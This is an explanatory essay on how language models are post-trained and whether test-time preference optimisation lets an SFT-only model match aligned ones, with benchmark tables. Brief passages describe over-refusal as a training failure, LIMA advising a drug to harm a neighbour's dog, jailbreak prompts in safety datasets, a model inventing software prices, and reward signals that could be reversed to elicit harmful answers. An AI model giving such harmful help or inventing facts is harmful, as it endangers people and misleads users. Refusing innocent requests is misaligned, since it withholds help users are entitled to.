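# Whether unaligned language models can match aligned ones at test time, and what this shows about the source of alignment

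## How a language model becomes an assistant

A language model is a neural network that, given some text, assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models trained in two phases. During pretraining, the network learns to predict text from a large collection of web pages, books and code. In post-training, which covers all later training, developers train it to answer questions, follow instructions and decline some requests. Much of post-training is called alignment because it is meant to make the model behave as people want.

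Researchers disagree about how much each phase contributes. Some think pretraining leaves a helpful and harmless assistant more or less ready inside the network, and post-training only brings it out. Others think post-training adds a good deal that was not there before. If pretraining contributes most of it, anyone who has the raw pretrained network already has most of an assistant. Methods that need little compute, applied while the model is in use, could then replace much of the training that needs a lot.

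### Pretraining and the base model

During pretraining, the network is repeatedly given the opening of a document and assigns probabilities to the next token. Each time, an algorithm slightly adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability in future. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a page that contains the question "What is 347 × 28?" and the start of a worked solution. Predicting the rest accurately requires the method of long multiplication. The network produced by pretraining alone is called a base model.

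A base model holds a great deal of knowledge but makes a poor assistant. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (January 2022) shows how its base model GPT-3 responded to a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. Instead of answering, GPT-3 produced four more requests, for explanations of gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution to a six-year-old. As Jan Leike, who then headed alignment research at OpenAI, explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), GPT-3 was continuing the text as if it came from some random web page, and on a web page a line like that may well belong to a list of similar lines.

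Sometimes a base model gives the right answer and then adds a lot of irrelevant text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gave the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model correctly continued with George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and some facts about the calendar. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) lists the usual failures: a base model repeats the question, invents further questions, adds background to the question, or answers in a way people find incoherent or unhelpful. In the Bush example, the model clearly had the knowledge and only presented it badly. Examples like this are a large part of why so many people find the "it was there all along" view attractive.

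### Supervised fine-tuning

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) set out the standard recipe for turning a base model into an assistant. OpenAI used the recipe to build InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. The first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model on example requests paired with good answers. About 40 contractors wrote the kind of answers they would like to see, and the training set had about 13,000 prompts. For the moon-landing request, a contractor would write a few short sentences that a small child could follow.

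The training objective barely changes. The model still learns to predict the next token, but Lambert explains that developers leave the request's tokens out of the loss calculation, so the model learns to produce answers rather than further requests. They also wrap each conversation in special markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. In a training exercise that accompanies Lambert's book, a base model with one billion parameters at first rambles and repeats the prompt, but after a few hundred training steps it gives concise answers and stops.

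After SFT, the model answers the moon-landing request by explaining the moon landing. But SFT only trains the model to imitate the example answer token by token, and gives it no information about why a reader would prefer that answer to another that is equally grammatical and on topic.

### Reward models and preference optimisation

Preference optimisation supplies that missing information by training on judgements of which answer is better. Suppose the SFT model produces three explanations of the moon landing. One is short and clear, another is accurate but full of orbital mechanics, and a third drifts into the history of the Cold War. A contractor ranks them. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank between four and nine answers at a time, on about 33,000 prompts, and used every pair in each ranking as a comparison, so nine answers gave 36.

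From these comparisons they trained a reward model, a separate network that takes a request *x* and an answer *y* and returns a single number, *r(x, y)*. Training fits the scores to the human choices through a simple formula:

P(answer A beats answer B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, A) − r(x, B)))

Only the gap between two answers' scores matters. If the gap is zero, people should choose each answer equally often. If it is one, they should choose the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time, and if it is two, about 88%. The reward model is a noisy stand-in for human judgement. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models predicted the choices of the contractors they had learned from 72% of the time, and those of other contractors 70% of the time. The contractors agreed with one another only 73% of the time, so there was little room for the models to predict their choices better.

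Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then uses the scores to change the assistant. The SFT model answers a fresh batch of requests, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the SFT model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. If the clear explanation of the moon landing scores well, the model becomes more likely to write explanations like it. The quantity to maximise is

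average reward − β × (distance from the SFT model)

where the distance is a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ (the KL divergence) and β sets how heavily it counts. The penalty is there because the reward model is reliable only on answers resembling those it learned from. Without it, training can drift towards odd text that happens to score highly.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches for the same goal with less machinery. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from a known mathematical fact about the quantity above. The model that maximises it gives each answer the probability

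π(y | x) = π_SFT(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where π_SFT is the SFT model's own probability for the answer and Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one. Turned around, the equation expresses the reward through the two models' probabilities, so a separate reward model becomes unnecessary. DPO works directly on pairs of answers. It raises the probability of the clear explanation relative to the one full of orbital mechanics, measured against the SFT model, and makes a larger correction where the model currently has the pair the wrong way round.

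The equation also bears on where good behaviour comes from. Taken literally, it implies that ideal preference optimisation only shifts probability among answers the SFT model could already give. That seems to fit the view that post-training only brings out what is already there, though the shift can be huge. With β at 0.1, a one-point advantage in reward multiplies an answer's probability relative to its rival's by about 22,000. An answer the SFT model would almost never have produced can become the usual one, and it's a fair question whether "already there" still describes it usefully.

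After this process, InstructGPT answered the moon-landing request with one plain sentence about people going to the Moon and sending back pictures for everyone to see. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They even preferred the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the GPT-3 with 175 billion. Lambert describes a stage since added to post-training, reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the answer, and says it takes a rising share of computing power.

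### Helpfulness and harmlessness as things to measure

Ouyang and colleagues adopted a definition of an aligned model as one that is helpful, honest and harmless. A helpful model follows instructions and infers what the user wants. They measured this mainly by asking contractors which of two outputs they preferred. A harmless model causes no physical, psychological or social harm, which was harder to test. Contractors first judged whether an output was "potentially harmful", but this required too much guessing about how someone would later use the text. The researchers replaced it with narrower questions about whether an output was inappropriate for a customer assistant, denigrated a protected group, or contained sexual or violent content. They also ran automatic toxicity tests.

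OpenAI published some of the scores stage by stage, averaged over model sizes:

| Measure | GPT-3 (base) | After SFT | After SFT and RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (lower is better) | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| Made-up facts (lower is better) | 0.414 | 0.078 | 0.172 |
| Truthfulness test (higher is better) | 0.224 | 0.206 | 0.413 |
| Suitable for a customer assistant (higher is better) | 0.811 | 0.880 | 0.902 |

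SFT accounts for nearly all of the fall in toxicity. RLHF doubled the score on the truthfulness test but reversed part of SFT's large reduction in made-up facts. So "aligned" covers several behaviours, and a model can learn them at different stages of training.

A model could also achieve low toxicity by refusing every request, but it would be useless. Refusing too much is a failure, so a fair test of harmlessness needs both harmful requests that the model should decline and innocent ones that it should answer, including some that sound alarming, such as how to kill a process on a computer. Lambert treats over-refusal as a form of over-optimisation, in which training optimises too hard for an imperfect measure of what people want. Helpfulness and harmlessness also conflict in practice. Ouyang and colleagues told contractors to put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness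 and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

### Changing behaviour without changing the weights

SFT, RLHF and DPO all change a model's weights, but a prompt can change its behaviour without changing them. One early method, which Marks and colleagues describe, places fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request. The base model is still only continuing a document, but the most likely continuation is now a helpful reply. Prompting closed part of the gap between GPT-3 and InstructGPT. Two of the InstructGPT researchers each spent an hour looking for the best prompt for GPT-3, and the better of the two reduced how often contractors preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 from 85% to 71%.

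One can also leave the prompt unchanged, sample several answers and keep the best. This is called Best-of-N when a reward model chooses among N answers. If one in ten of GPT-3's attempts at the moon-landing request were a proper explanation, ten attempts would include at least one about 65% of the time, and thirty attempts about 96% of the time. Selection cannot help if good answers never appear, and, as Lambert notes of a related training method, extra attempts help only if the reward model can distinguish good answers from bad ones.

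Prompting and selection are both forms of test-time alignment, which improves answers while the model is in use, without changing its weights. A system can combine them, for instance by adding the reward model's evaluation of one batch of answers to the prompt for the next batch.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The idea that post-training mostly brings out existing abilities is about as old as the recipe itself. OpenAI wrote in 2022 that its procedure in a sense "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had. It reasoned that the procedure could teach the model little that was new because it used less than 2% of the computing power and data of pretraining.

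In May 2023, Zhou, Liu and colleagues named this idea the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA*. The hypothesis is that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". They reasoned that, if this is true, a fairly small set of examples should be enough to align a model.

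They tested this by fine-tuning the base model LLaMA 65B on 1,000 examples, with no preference data. Of these, 750 came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for creative writing. The researchers wrote another 200 and took the last 50 from an existing collection of tasks. Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with well-known assistants on 300 new prompts. They rated LIMA's answer as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of cases, and as good as or better than that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65%. In side experiments with a smaller model, using up to sixteen times as much data of the same kind did not improve the results. But adding 30 sample dialogues to the original 1,000 examples raised LIMA's share of excellent replies in longer conversations from 45% to 76%.

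These numbers are striking for so little training, but they are weaker evidence than the hypothesis needs. The 43% includes ties, and GPT-4 won outright more than half the time. Judges can also favour an answer for its style rather than its content. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared a model fine-tuned on the LIMA examples with one fine-tuned on 1,000 school mathematics problems. The LIMA-style model got many more mathematics problems wrong but won more of the head-to-head comparisons. Lambert thinks Zhou and colleagues had some of the right intuitions for the wrong reasons. He expects the "bringing out" picture to hold for light post-training but not for the heavy reinforcement learning now used to train leading models. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) object in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* that words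 such as "knowledge" and "capabilities" were never defined, and they offer a formal version of the hypothesis.

The hypothesis seems weakest on harmlessness, because knowing when to withhold help is hard to describe as a format. Only 13 of LIMA's 1,000 training examples showed the assistant declining a request in whole or in part. LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. It did worst when the intent was implicit. For example, when a user described a plan to slip something into the food of a neighbour's barking dog, LIMA recommended a drug and started to explain how to give it.

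Even so, people could test the hypothesis further. If 1,000 examples are enough because the assistant is already in the weights, perhaps no weight needs to change at all. Lin and colleagues started from LIMA and asked how well prompting alone could align a base model. In January 2025, researchers reported that a model with SFT but no preference optimisation had outperformed Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, Meta's fully post-trained model, after two rounds of revising its own answers with guidance from a reward model. This result leaves open whether helpfulness and harmlessness were already in the pretrained weights, as many readers inferred, or came from the earlier fine-tuning and the reward model.

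## The experiment in which two test-time steps closed the gap

Li, Hu and colleagues (2025) reported this result in *Test-Time Preference Optimization*, and the method is known as TPO. A model writes several answers to a request, and a reward model scores them. The first model then writes a critique explaining why the best answer beat the worst, and uses it to write new answers. Its weights don't change. In the version that appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025, Li and colleagues call the starting model "initially unaligned".

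### How the loop works

Given a request, a model and a reward model, TPO runs like this:

1. Sample N answers from the model, score each with the reward model, and store the answers and scores in a cache.
2. Take the highest-scoring and the lowest-scoring answer in the cache.
3. Show the model the request and both answers, marked as "chosen" and "rejected", and have it explain the strengths and weaknesses of each. This critique is the "textual loss".
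4. Have the model turn the critique into instructions for improving the chosen answer. These are the "textual gradient".
5. Have the model follow the instructions to write N new answers, then score them and add them to the cache.
6. Go back to step 2 until D rounds are complete, then return the highest-scoring answer in the cache.

The names come from an analogy with ordinary training, which Li and colleagues took over from TextGrad, an earlier framework for improving text through written feedback. Training computes a loss, which measures how bad the model's output is, and a gradient, which gives the direction in which to adjust each weight:

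θ ← θ − α × (gradient of the loss)

Here θ stands for the weights and α for the size of the adjustment. TPO's "loss" and "gradient" are paragraphs of English, not calculated quantities, and they change only the context φ, the text the model reads before it answers. TPO keeps θ fixed and searches for a φ that makes good answers probable, which training does by changing θ.

The model that writes the answers never receives the reward model's scores. In one of the paper's examples, a question about good universities for robotics, an answer that named only MIT scored −6.5 and one that listed five universities scored −0.3. Under the usual formula for reward models, that gap implies people would prefer the longer answer more than 99% of the time. But the writing model is told only that the longer answer won, and has to infer why.

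Another example shows a whole round for the question "How do you get water in the desert?" The chosen answer listed five methods: digging wells, collecting rainwater, finding springs or oases, removing the salt from seawater, and catching fog in nets. The rejected answer was one sentence recommending digging a hole and waiting for water to collect, or gathering the morning dew. The model generated a critique that described the chosen answer as comprehensive and practical and the rejected one as oversimplified. It then generated instructions to add real examples, discuss the limitations of each method, give further tips such as how to save water, and cite sources.

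The rewritten answer keeps the five methods in the same order and mostly in the same words. It adds an example to each: Bedouin wells, rainwater harvesting in the Negev, an oasis at Petra, desalination in Saudi Arabia and fog nets in the Atacama. It also adds a closing passage recommending water-efficient appliances and water recycling. The model cited no sources and added almost nothing about limitations, so it followed about half of its own instructions.

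People understandably read this as bringing out something that was already there. The examples about the Bedouin and the Atacama came from the model's weights, since the reward model contributed only a ranking and the researchers' prompts don't mention water. It is less clear that the new answer is better, because a stranded hiker might find the rejected sentence about dew more useful than advice on household appliances.

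The loop also has no step for checking facts. When the instructions for a question about 2D animation software called for pricing information, the model gave a price for every program on its list without looking anything up. For a question about removing colour spill from an image, it copied the old answer and pasted the instructions onto the end, so the user got advice to test the algorithm and add illustrations.

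### The models and the settings

The unaligned model was Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-70B-SFT, which Lambert and others made in 2024 by supervised fine-tuning of Meta's base model Llama-3.1-70B. It had no preference optimisation, but it had already had substantial training beyond the base model.

Li and colleagues compared it with two aligned models, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and one they trained themselves from the same SFT model. To train the second, they sampled five answers to each of about 64,000 requests, had a reward model pick the best and the worst, and used these pairs for DPO. The DPO model makes the cleaner comparison because it shares its starting weights and reward model with the TPO runs, which put the feedback in the prompt instead of training it into the weights.

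The experiment used two reward models, each with eight billion parameters. One was FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, which had also picked the pairs for DPO, and the other came from the same Tülu 3 project as the SFT model. The standard setting was five answers a round (N = 5) and two rounds of revision (D = 2). With the first batch, that makes 15 answers, two critiques and two sets of instructions, or 19 texts for every reply the user sees.

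The researchers ran the loop for five rounds, tracked the average reward, and settled on two. The first round improved the reward most, and later rounds added less. After two rounds, the SFT model's average reward matched or exceeded that of both aligned models, whichever reward model was used. Its scores across five answers to the same request also varied less than the aligned models' after TPO, though they had varied more before it.

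### The results

A rising reward score shows only that the loop can produce answers that its own reward model rates more highly, so Li and colleagues also ran standard benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard measure how often a judge prefers a model's answers to those of a fixed baseline model. AlpacaEval 2 also has a length-controlled version, which corrects for the judge's tendency to favour longer answers. XSTest measures whether a model refuses unsafe requests and answers safe ones, and MATH-500 contains 500 mathematics problems. For HH-RLHF, a set of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, the score is the average reward from FsfairX, the same reward model that guided the answers in most of the TPO runs.

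| Benchmark (higher is better) | SFT alone | SFT + TPO, FsfairX | SFT + TPO, Tülu reward model | SFT + TPO, larger run | DPO | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | 27.8 | 33.0 | 33.2 | 37.8 | 32.3 | 36.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2, raw win rate (%) | 16.8 | 40.5 | 39.5 | 55.7 | 23.1 | 34.9 |
| Arena-Hard (%) | 44.1 | 69.7 | 70.5 | 77.5 | 50.4 | 59.0 |
| HH-RLHF (average reward) | −4.1 | −0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | −2.8 | −0.5 |
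| XSTest (%) | 87.8 | 90.4 | 89.8 | 89.6 | 89.8 | 88.7 |
| MATH-500 (%) | 61.8 | 71.2 | 70.0 | 71.8 | 63.4 | 66.4 |

The most striking result was on Arena-Hard, where two rounds raised the SFT model's score from 44.1 to about 70. That is higher than Instruct's 59.0 and the leaderboard score of Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, a model almost six times the size. On BeaverTails, a set of 700 safety prompts that FsfairX also grades, TPO scored −4.8 or −4.1 depending on the reward model, compared with −6.4 for Instruct and −6.7 for DPO.

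The exception is length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, where the standard setting reached only about 33 against Instruct's 36.9. To pass Instruct, the researchers needed a larger run with five rounds of 20 answers, which produced 120 answers per request instead of 15 and scored 37.8. Two rounds added about 24 points to the raw win rate but only about 5 to the length-controlled one, so much of the raw gain probably came from longer answers.

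Length is unlikely to explain the nine-point gain in mathematics, where an answer is either right or wrong. But a reward model that can pick out a sound solution from 15 attempts at each problem will raise the score even if the critiques contribute nothing.

### Revising against sampling

To measure how much revision adds, Li and colleagues compared TPO with Best-of-N, which is the same as TPO with no rounds of revision. They let Best-of-N generate 30 or 60 answers, while TPO generated 15, and had GPT-4 judge the results on 100 randomly chosen requests. TPO won 65.2% of the comparisons with Best-of-30 and 57.5% of those with Best-of-60.

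The conference poster by Li and colleagues breaks these averages down by dataset. Against Best-of-30, TPO won 61.0% on AlpacaEval 2, 60.3% on Arena-Hard and 74.2% on HH-RLHF. Against Best-of-60, the figures were 59.3%, 53.5% and 59.7%. With at most 100 requests per dataset, 53.5% is hard to distinguish from an even split. Still, TPO did at least as well as Best-of-60 while generating a quarter as many answers.

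Revision can do this because it changes what the model is likely to write. Suppose the plain request produces an excellent answer one time in a thousand. Sixty attempts will include one about 6% of the time. If good instructions raise the chance to one in ten, five attempts will include one about 41% of the time. Li and colleagues' experiments on width and depth fit this explanation. Four rounds of five answers scored about as well on HH-RLHF as three rounds of ten or two rounds of fifteen. Counting the first batch, those settings use 25, 40 and 45 answers, so with more rounds the model reached about the same reward using fewer answers.

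A simpler loop, in which the model critiques only its best answer and never sees a rejected one, also raised the SFT model's reward steadily. TPO achieved a higher reward only from the second round on. So the first round's gain doesn't seem to depend much on the contrast between a good and a bad answer, though the reward model still chose which answer to revise. The simpler loop helped little on models that had already had preference optimisation.

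### Giving the aligned models the same help

The main result compares an SFT model that gets 15 attempts and two rounds of advice with an Instruct model that gets one attempt and no advice. Li and colleagues found that TPO also improved the aligned models. Instruct rose from 59.0 to 69.5 on Arena-Hard and from 66.4 to 71.6 on MATH-500. Mistral-Small-Instruct-2409, an aligned model with 22 billion parameters, rose from 53.8 to 72.2 on Arena-Hard and from 45.7 to 53.4 on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2.

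The comparison is fairer when both 70-billion-parameter models use the same loop, the same reward model and the same number of rounds. The SFT model and Instruct then score almost the same on Arena-Hard (69.7 and 69.5) and MATH-500 (71.2 and 71.6), and the SFT model is slightly ahead on XSTest (90.4 to 89.6). Instruct leads on the other benchmarks, by 39.1 to 33.0 on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, 48.5 to 40.5 on the raw version, 1.3 to −0.6 on HH-RLHF and −3.6 to −4.8 on BeaverTails.

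TPO closed the gap between the SFT model and an unaided Instruct, but Meta's post-training still gave Instruct an advantage that TPO didn't make up. If two rounds of revision brought out everything that post-training would have, the two models should have scored equally throughout. However, Instruct differs from the SFT model in more than its preference training, so we can't tell from the remaining gap which part of Meta's post-training produced it.

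### The model that got worse

TPO failed on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. When Li and colleagues ran the loop on HH-RLHF, the average reward of the model's answers fell with each round. The cache partly protects the user from this decline, because the final choice still includes the first batch. The researchers concluded that a model must already be good at following instructions before it can use a written critique. They suggest that smaller models might benefit from training specifically in writing and applying critiques.

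TPO failed on the 8B model, which had already undergone preference optimisation, and succeeded on the 70B model, which had not. Preference optimisation is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for TPO to work. The model must be able to read a critique and act on it, and base models follow instructions poorly. Li and colleagues never ran TPO on a base model, and the 8B result gives some reason to doubt that it would have worked.

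Revision can also fail in larger models. *RefineBench* (2025) measured how well models improve their own answers over five turns without guidance, scoring each answer against a checklist. Scores fell from 17.9% to 11.5% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from 35.0% to 29.1% for the 70B version, and from 37.1% to 34.1% for the 405B version. The tasks differ from those in the TPO experiment, so the numbers don't transfer directly, but they suggest that a 70B model revising without guidance may well make its answers worse, and that the reward model's choices help substantially to prevent this in TPO.

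TPO does help the 8B model on some tasks. In *Test-Time Alignment for Large Language Models via Textual Model Predictive Control*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran TPO on the same model with their own reward models. They had it translate Chinese literary texts and scored the translations on a scale up to 100. TPO raised the score from 84.4 to 88.8 for translations into English and from 86.3 to 92.6 for Russian, but lowered it from 89.0 to 87.7 for German. On short Python programming problems, extra rounds brought only marginal gains, and the model solved 48% after four rounds. Wang and colleagues' own method, which saves the best passages from earlier attempts and builds new answers around them, reached 61%. Perhaps a small model can use feedback on a narrow task with a clear goal, but struggles when the goal is as vague as being more helpful.

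### What it costs

Li and colleagues present TPO as a low-compute alternative to training. They estimate that training the DPO model took 72,840 PFLOPs (one PFLOP is a million billion arithmetic operations) and that TPO takes about 9.3 PFLOPs per query, or about 0.013% as much.

But a developer trains a model once and runs TPO on every query. Dividing 72,840 by 9.3 gives about 7,800 queries, after which DPO uses less compute in total. The exact figure is slightly higher because the DPO model also uses some compute on each answer. Over a million queries, TPO would use about 128 times as much compute as the training run. TPO makes sense for a researcher who wants to try out a new reward model quickly, or for a small number of requests where quality matters a lot, but training makes more sense for a popular chatbot.

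Users also have to wait longer. Wang and colleagues timed long replies from the 8B model, without the software that normally speeds TPO up. A reply took 8 seconds without TPO, 90 seconds with two rounds of it, and 148 seconds with four. The four-round run needed two graphics cards because one ran out of memory.

The computation used per query matters more than the total when judging where good behaviour comes from. An enormous search could turn up almost anything, so it would be odd to say the model already had what the search found. Fifteen answers and four short pieces of commentary is a small search, which is a large part of why the result impressed people.

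### A follow-up with a less clear result

In November 2025, a group at Xidian University released *Textual Self-Attention Network* (TSAN), a method that builds on TPO, and reran the main comparison (Mo, Ruan and colleagues, 2026). TPO revises one answer at a time, but different answers may be good in different ways, so TSAN takes the four highest-scoring answers and has the model compare them in writing. The model then merges their strengths into a new answer, critiques it, and uses the critique to write four more. The reward model scores all the answers, and the cycle repeats three or five times.

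They used the same SFT model and the FsfairX reward model, but compressed the weights of the 70B models to about four bits each so that they would need less memory. With five rounds for both methods, Mo and colleagues obtained these scores:

| Benchmark (higher is better) | SFT alone | SFT + TPO | SFT + TSAN | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | 3.01 | 18.28 | 18.57 | 21.73 |
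| AlpacaEval 2, raw win rate (%) | 4.91 | 22.15 | 17.05 | 18.18 |
| Arena-Hard 2 (%) | 5.5 | 6.0 | 8.5 | 6.8 |
| HH-RLHF (average reward) | −6.65 | −2.96 | −2.88 | −2.45 |
| BeaverTails (average reward) | −10.07 | −6.53 | −6.45 | −7.50 |
| XSTest (%) | 75.2 | 76.6 | 78.8 | 69.2 |
| MATH-500 (%) | 22.0 | 32.0 | 28.2 | 24.0 |

TSAN scores higher than Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on four of the seven measures and lower on both versions of AlpacaEval 2 and on HH-RLHF, although the abstract states that it outperforms that model. TPO is also ahead on four and behind on three, including Arena-Hard 2, where it scored 6.0 against 6.8. That lower score doesn't clearly reverse TPO's most striking result, because Arena-Hard 2 uses different requests and a much stronger baseline, OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini. A difference of 0.8 points on 750 requests could also easily be chance.

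The scores are strangely low overall. Instruct solved 66.4% of MATH-500 in the original experiment but only 24.0% here, and the SFT model's length-controlled AlpacaEval score fell from 27.8 to 3.01. Compressing a model to four bits doesn't normally destroy most of its mathematical ability, so something else about the set-up probably changed too. The rerun is therefore better evidence of how the methods rank than of how good any of them is. It does confirm that a loop guided by a reward model greatly improves the SFT model's scores, and that the SFT model has the most trouble matching Instruct on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2.

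Mo and colleagues also ran TSAN on Instruct. With five rounds, it beat the SFT model with TSAN on all seven measures, though their BeaverTails scores were nearly equal (−6.44 against −6.45). Instruct scored 38.0 against 28.2 on MATH-500 and 26.51 against 18.57 on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2. As in the original experiment, the model with full post-training generally does better when both models use the test-time loop.

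The 8B model that failed under TPO improved under TSAN, with its reward on HH-RLHF rising over the first few rounds. Mo and colleagues think a small model finds it easier to compare and merge concrete answers than to act on its own abstract critique. If so, the earlier failure reflects the procedure as much as the weights, and a behaviour that one method can't bring out may still appear under another.

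Newer models also gain from these loops. On Arena-Hard 2, gpt-oss-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, rose from 72.5 to 75.2 with TPO and to 82.8 with TSAN, close to the 84.4 that the larger gpt-oss-120B scored without either loop. Qwen-3-Plus, a proprietary model, rose from 47.3 to 72.1 with TSAN. But its length-controlled AlpacaEval score fell from 65.08 to 57.56 while its raw win rate rose, which again suggests that the loops favour longer answers. TSAN takes 11.78 PFLOPs per query, so after about 6,200 queries, training takes less total compute.

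### From the result to a claim about pretraining

Li and colleagues explain their result by an "innate capacity" of language models to interpret and act on a reward model's feedback. That is a claim about the ability to take advice. The stronger conclusion, that helpfulness and harmlessness were in the pretrained weights all along, needs an argument with four premises:

1. The starting model was unaligned.
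2. After two steps, it matched an aligned model.
3. The steps supplied little from outside the model.
4. If a behaviour takes so little to bring out, it was already in the weights.

The "unaligned" starting model had already been through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which could have taught it the behaviour. Without some further reason to think that SFT contributed little, the argument shows at most what was in the SFT model's weights, not what the model learned in pretraining.

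Whether the unaligned model matched the aligned one also depends on the benchmark and on whether Instruct gets the same help. But even if the two steps brought out only most of what distinguishes an aligned model, one could still conclude that most of it was there beforehand.

The claim that the steps supplied little is stronger than it may look, at least if we count information. In the first round, the reward model picks the best and worst of five answers, which it can do in 20 ways. In the second, it picks the best and worst of ten, in 90 ways, and at the end it picks one answer out of 15. Together these choices carry at most log₂(20 × 90 × 15), or about 15 bits, less than the 16 bits a computer normally uses to store two letters of English text. The prompts add some general instructions about giving feedback but nothing about the request itself. However, the reward model had to learn from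 a great many human judgements before it could make these choices well.

The last premise, which links the experiment to the weights, is clearly at least partly right. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can only steer a model towards outputs that its capabilities already support, and the same should be true of TPO. No instructions would have led the model to mention the Bedouin wells if it had never learned about them.

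But a model that can write a good answer may not tend to give it. In a game of twenty questions, the guesser must already know of the object to name it, and the other player's answers supply only the 20 bits needed to pick it out. Similarly, the SFT model could write the longer answer about the desert, and the reward model supplied the information that this was the kind of answer to prefer.

Wang and colleagues warn that the same loop could steer a model towards harmful or toxic content if the reward signal were malicious or biased. If someone reversed the reward model's ranking, about 15 bits per request might be enough to bring out answers that people would hate, which, by the fourth premise, were also already in the weights.

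## What "unaligned" and "match" mean in this result

Li and colleagues call their starting model unaligned only because it has had no preference optimisation. That makes sense in a paper about preference optimisation, but the argument about pretraining works only if "unaligned" means that nobody has yet taught the model to be helpful or to refuse anything.

### What the SFT model had already learned

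Anyone can check the starting model's fine-tuning data, because its makers released it. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (*Tülu 3*, 2024) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-70B on 939,344 prompts with answers. Two passes through the set took 50 hours on 64 GPUs. By comparison, LIMA used 1,000 examples, and InstructGPT's supervised fine-tuning stage used about 13,000.

About 334,000 of the prompts are mathematics problems and 142,000 are programming tasks. Another 100,000 come from real users' conversations with GPT-4, and about 30,000 train the model to follow constraints such as writing exactly three paragraphs. A further 110,983, or 12% of the total, train the model when to refuse and when not to.

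Two collections, WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, supply 50,000 of these safety prompts each. Both mix harmful requests with harmless ones. Some are stated plainly, and others are jailbreaks, which disguise a request to trick the model into helping. The other 10,983 prompts come from CoCoNot, which covers a wider range of requests an assistant shouldn't simply answer, including ones that are incomplete, have no definite answer, or treat the model as a human being. Lambert and colleagues found that adding contrasting prompts, which resemble the CoCoNot requests but deserve an answer, helped stop the model from refusing safe requests.

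An 8B version of the model trained without the safety data averaged 74.7 on six safety benchmarks, down from 93.1 with it, while most other skills stayed about the same. So a good part of this model's harmlessness came from one part of its fine-tuning data. The 74.7 is still high for a model with no dedicated safety examples, and about the same as the 75.2 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which could be a reason to credit pretraining. But the score doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining, because the remaining data still included the conversations with GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained to refuse some requests.

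The SFT model never trained on a preference judgement itself, but it learned from many answers that human preferences had already shaped. Lambert and colleagues generally kept existing answers by people or by leading models such as GPT-4o. Where a prompt had no answer, or only one from a weaker model, they had GPT-4o write a new one, including for the prompts from WildGuardMix. OpenAI had already put GPT-4o through preference training.

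The 70B SFT model refused more reliably than the aligned model in the headline comparison. It averaged 94.4 on the six safety benchmarks, while Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct averaged 76.5, both without a test-time loop. Two of the six benchmarks come from the same projects as the training prompts, which probably raises the SFT model's scores, although Lambert and colleagues removed prompts that overlapped. The SFT model also leads on the other four. The first premise is therefore false for harmlessness, because the starting model had already learned to refuse from over a hundred thousand examples.

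### Three kinds of starting model

Even a real base model may have learned from assistant data, though early ones were trained on little of it. GPT-3 and the first LLaMA models, one of which Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned to make LIMA, learned mostly from text that people wrote before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In that text, many people answer questions and some decline to, but there are very few conversations with chatbots. The developers also didn't add example dialogues to prepare the models for fine-tuning.

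More recent base models have often had such preparation. Alibaba wrote in its 2024 report on Qwen2 that it had used earlier Qwen models to filter and generate pretraining text, and had mixed in "high-quality multi-task instruction data". Google filtered Gemma 2's pretraining text to make unsafe output less likely. Even developers who don't deliberately add such data will now collect some of the chatbot conversations that people have posted online.

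The Allen Institute for AI, which made Tülu 3, publishes enough about its base models to show how much instruction data pretraining can include. Its OLMo 2 models went through midtraining, a late phase of pretraining that uses a smaller set of selected text. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) lists 17 billion tokens of instruction data in the collection for that phase. These tokens come from Flan, a dataset that rephrases standard language tasks as instructions.

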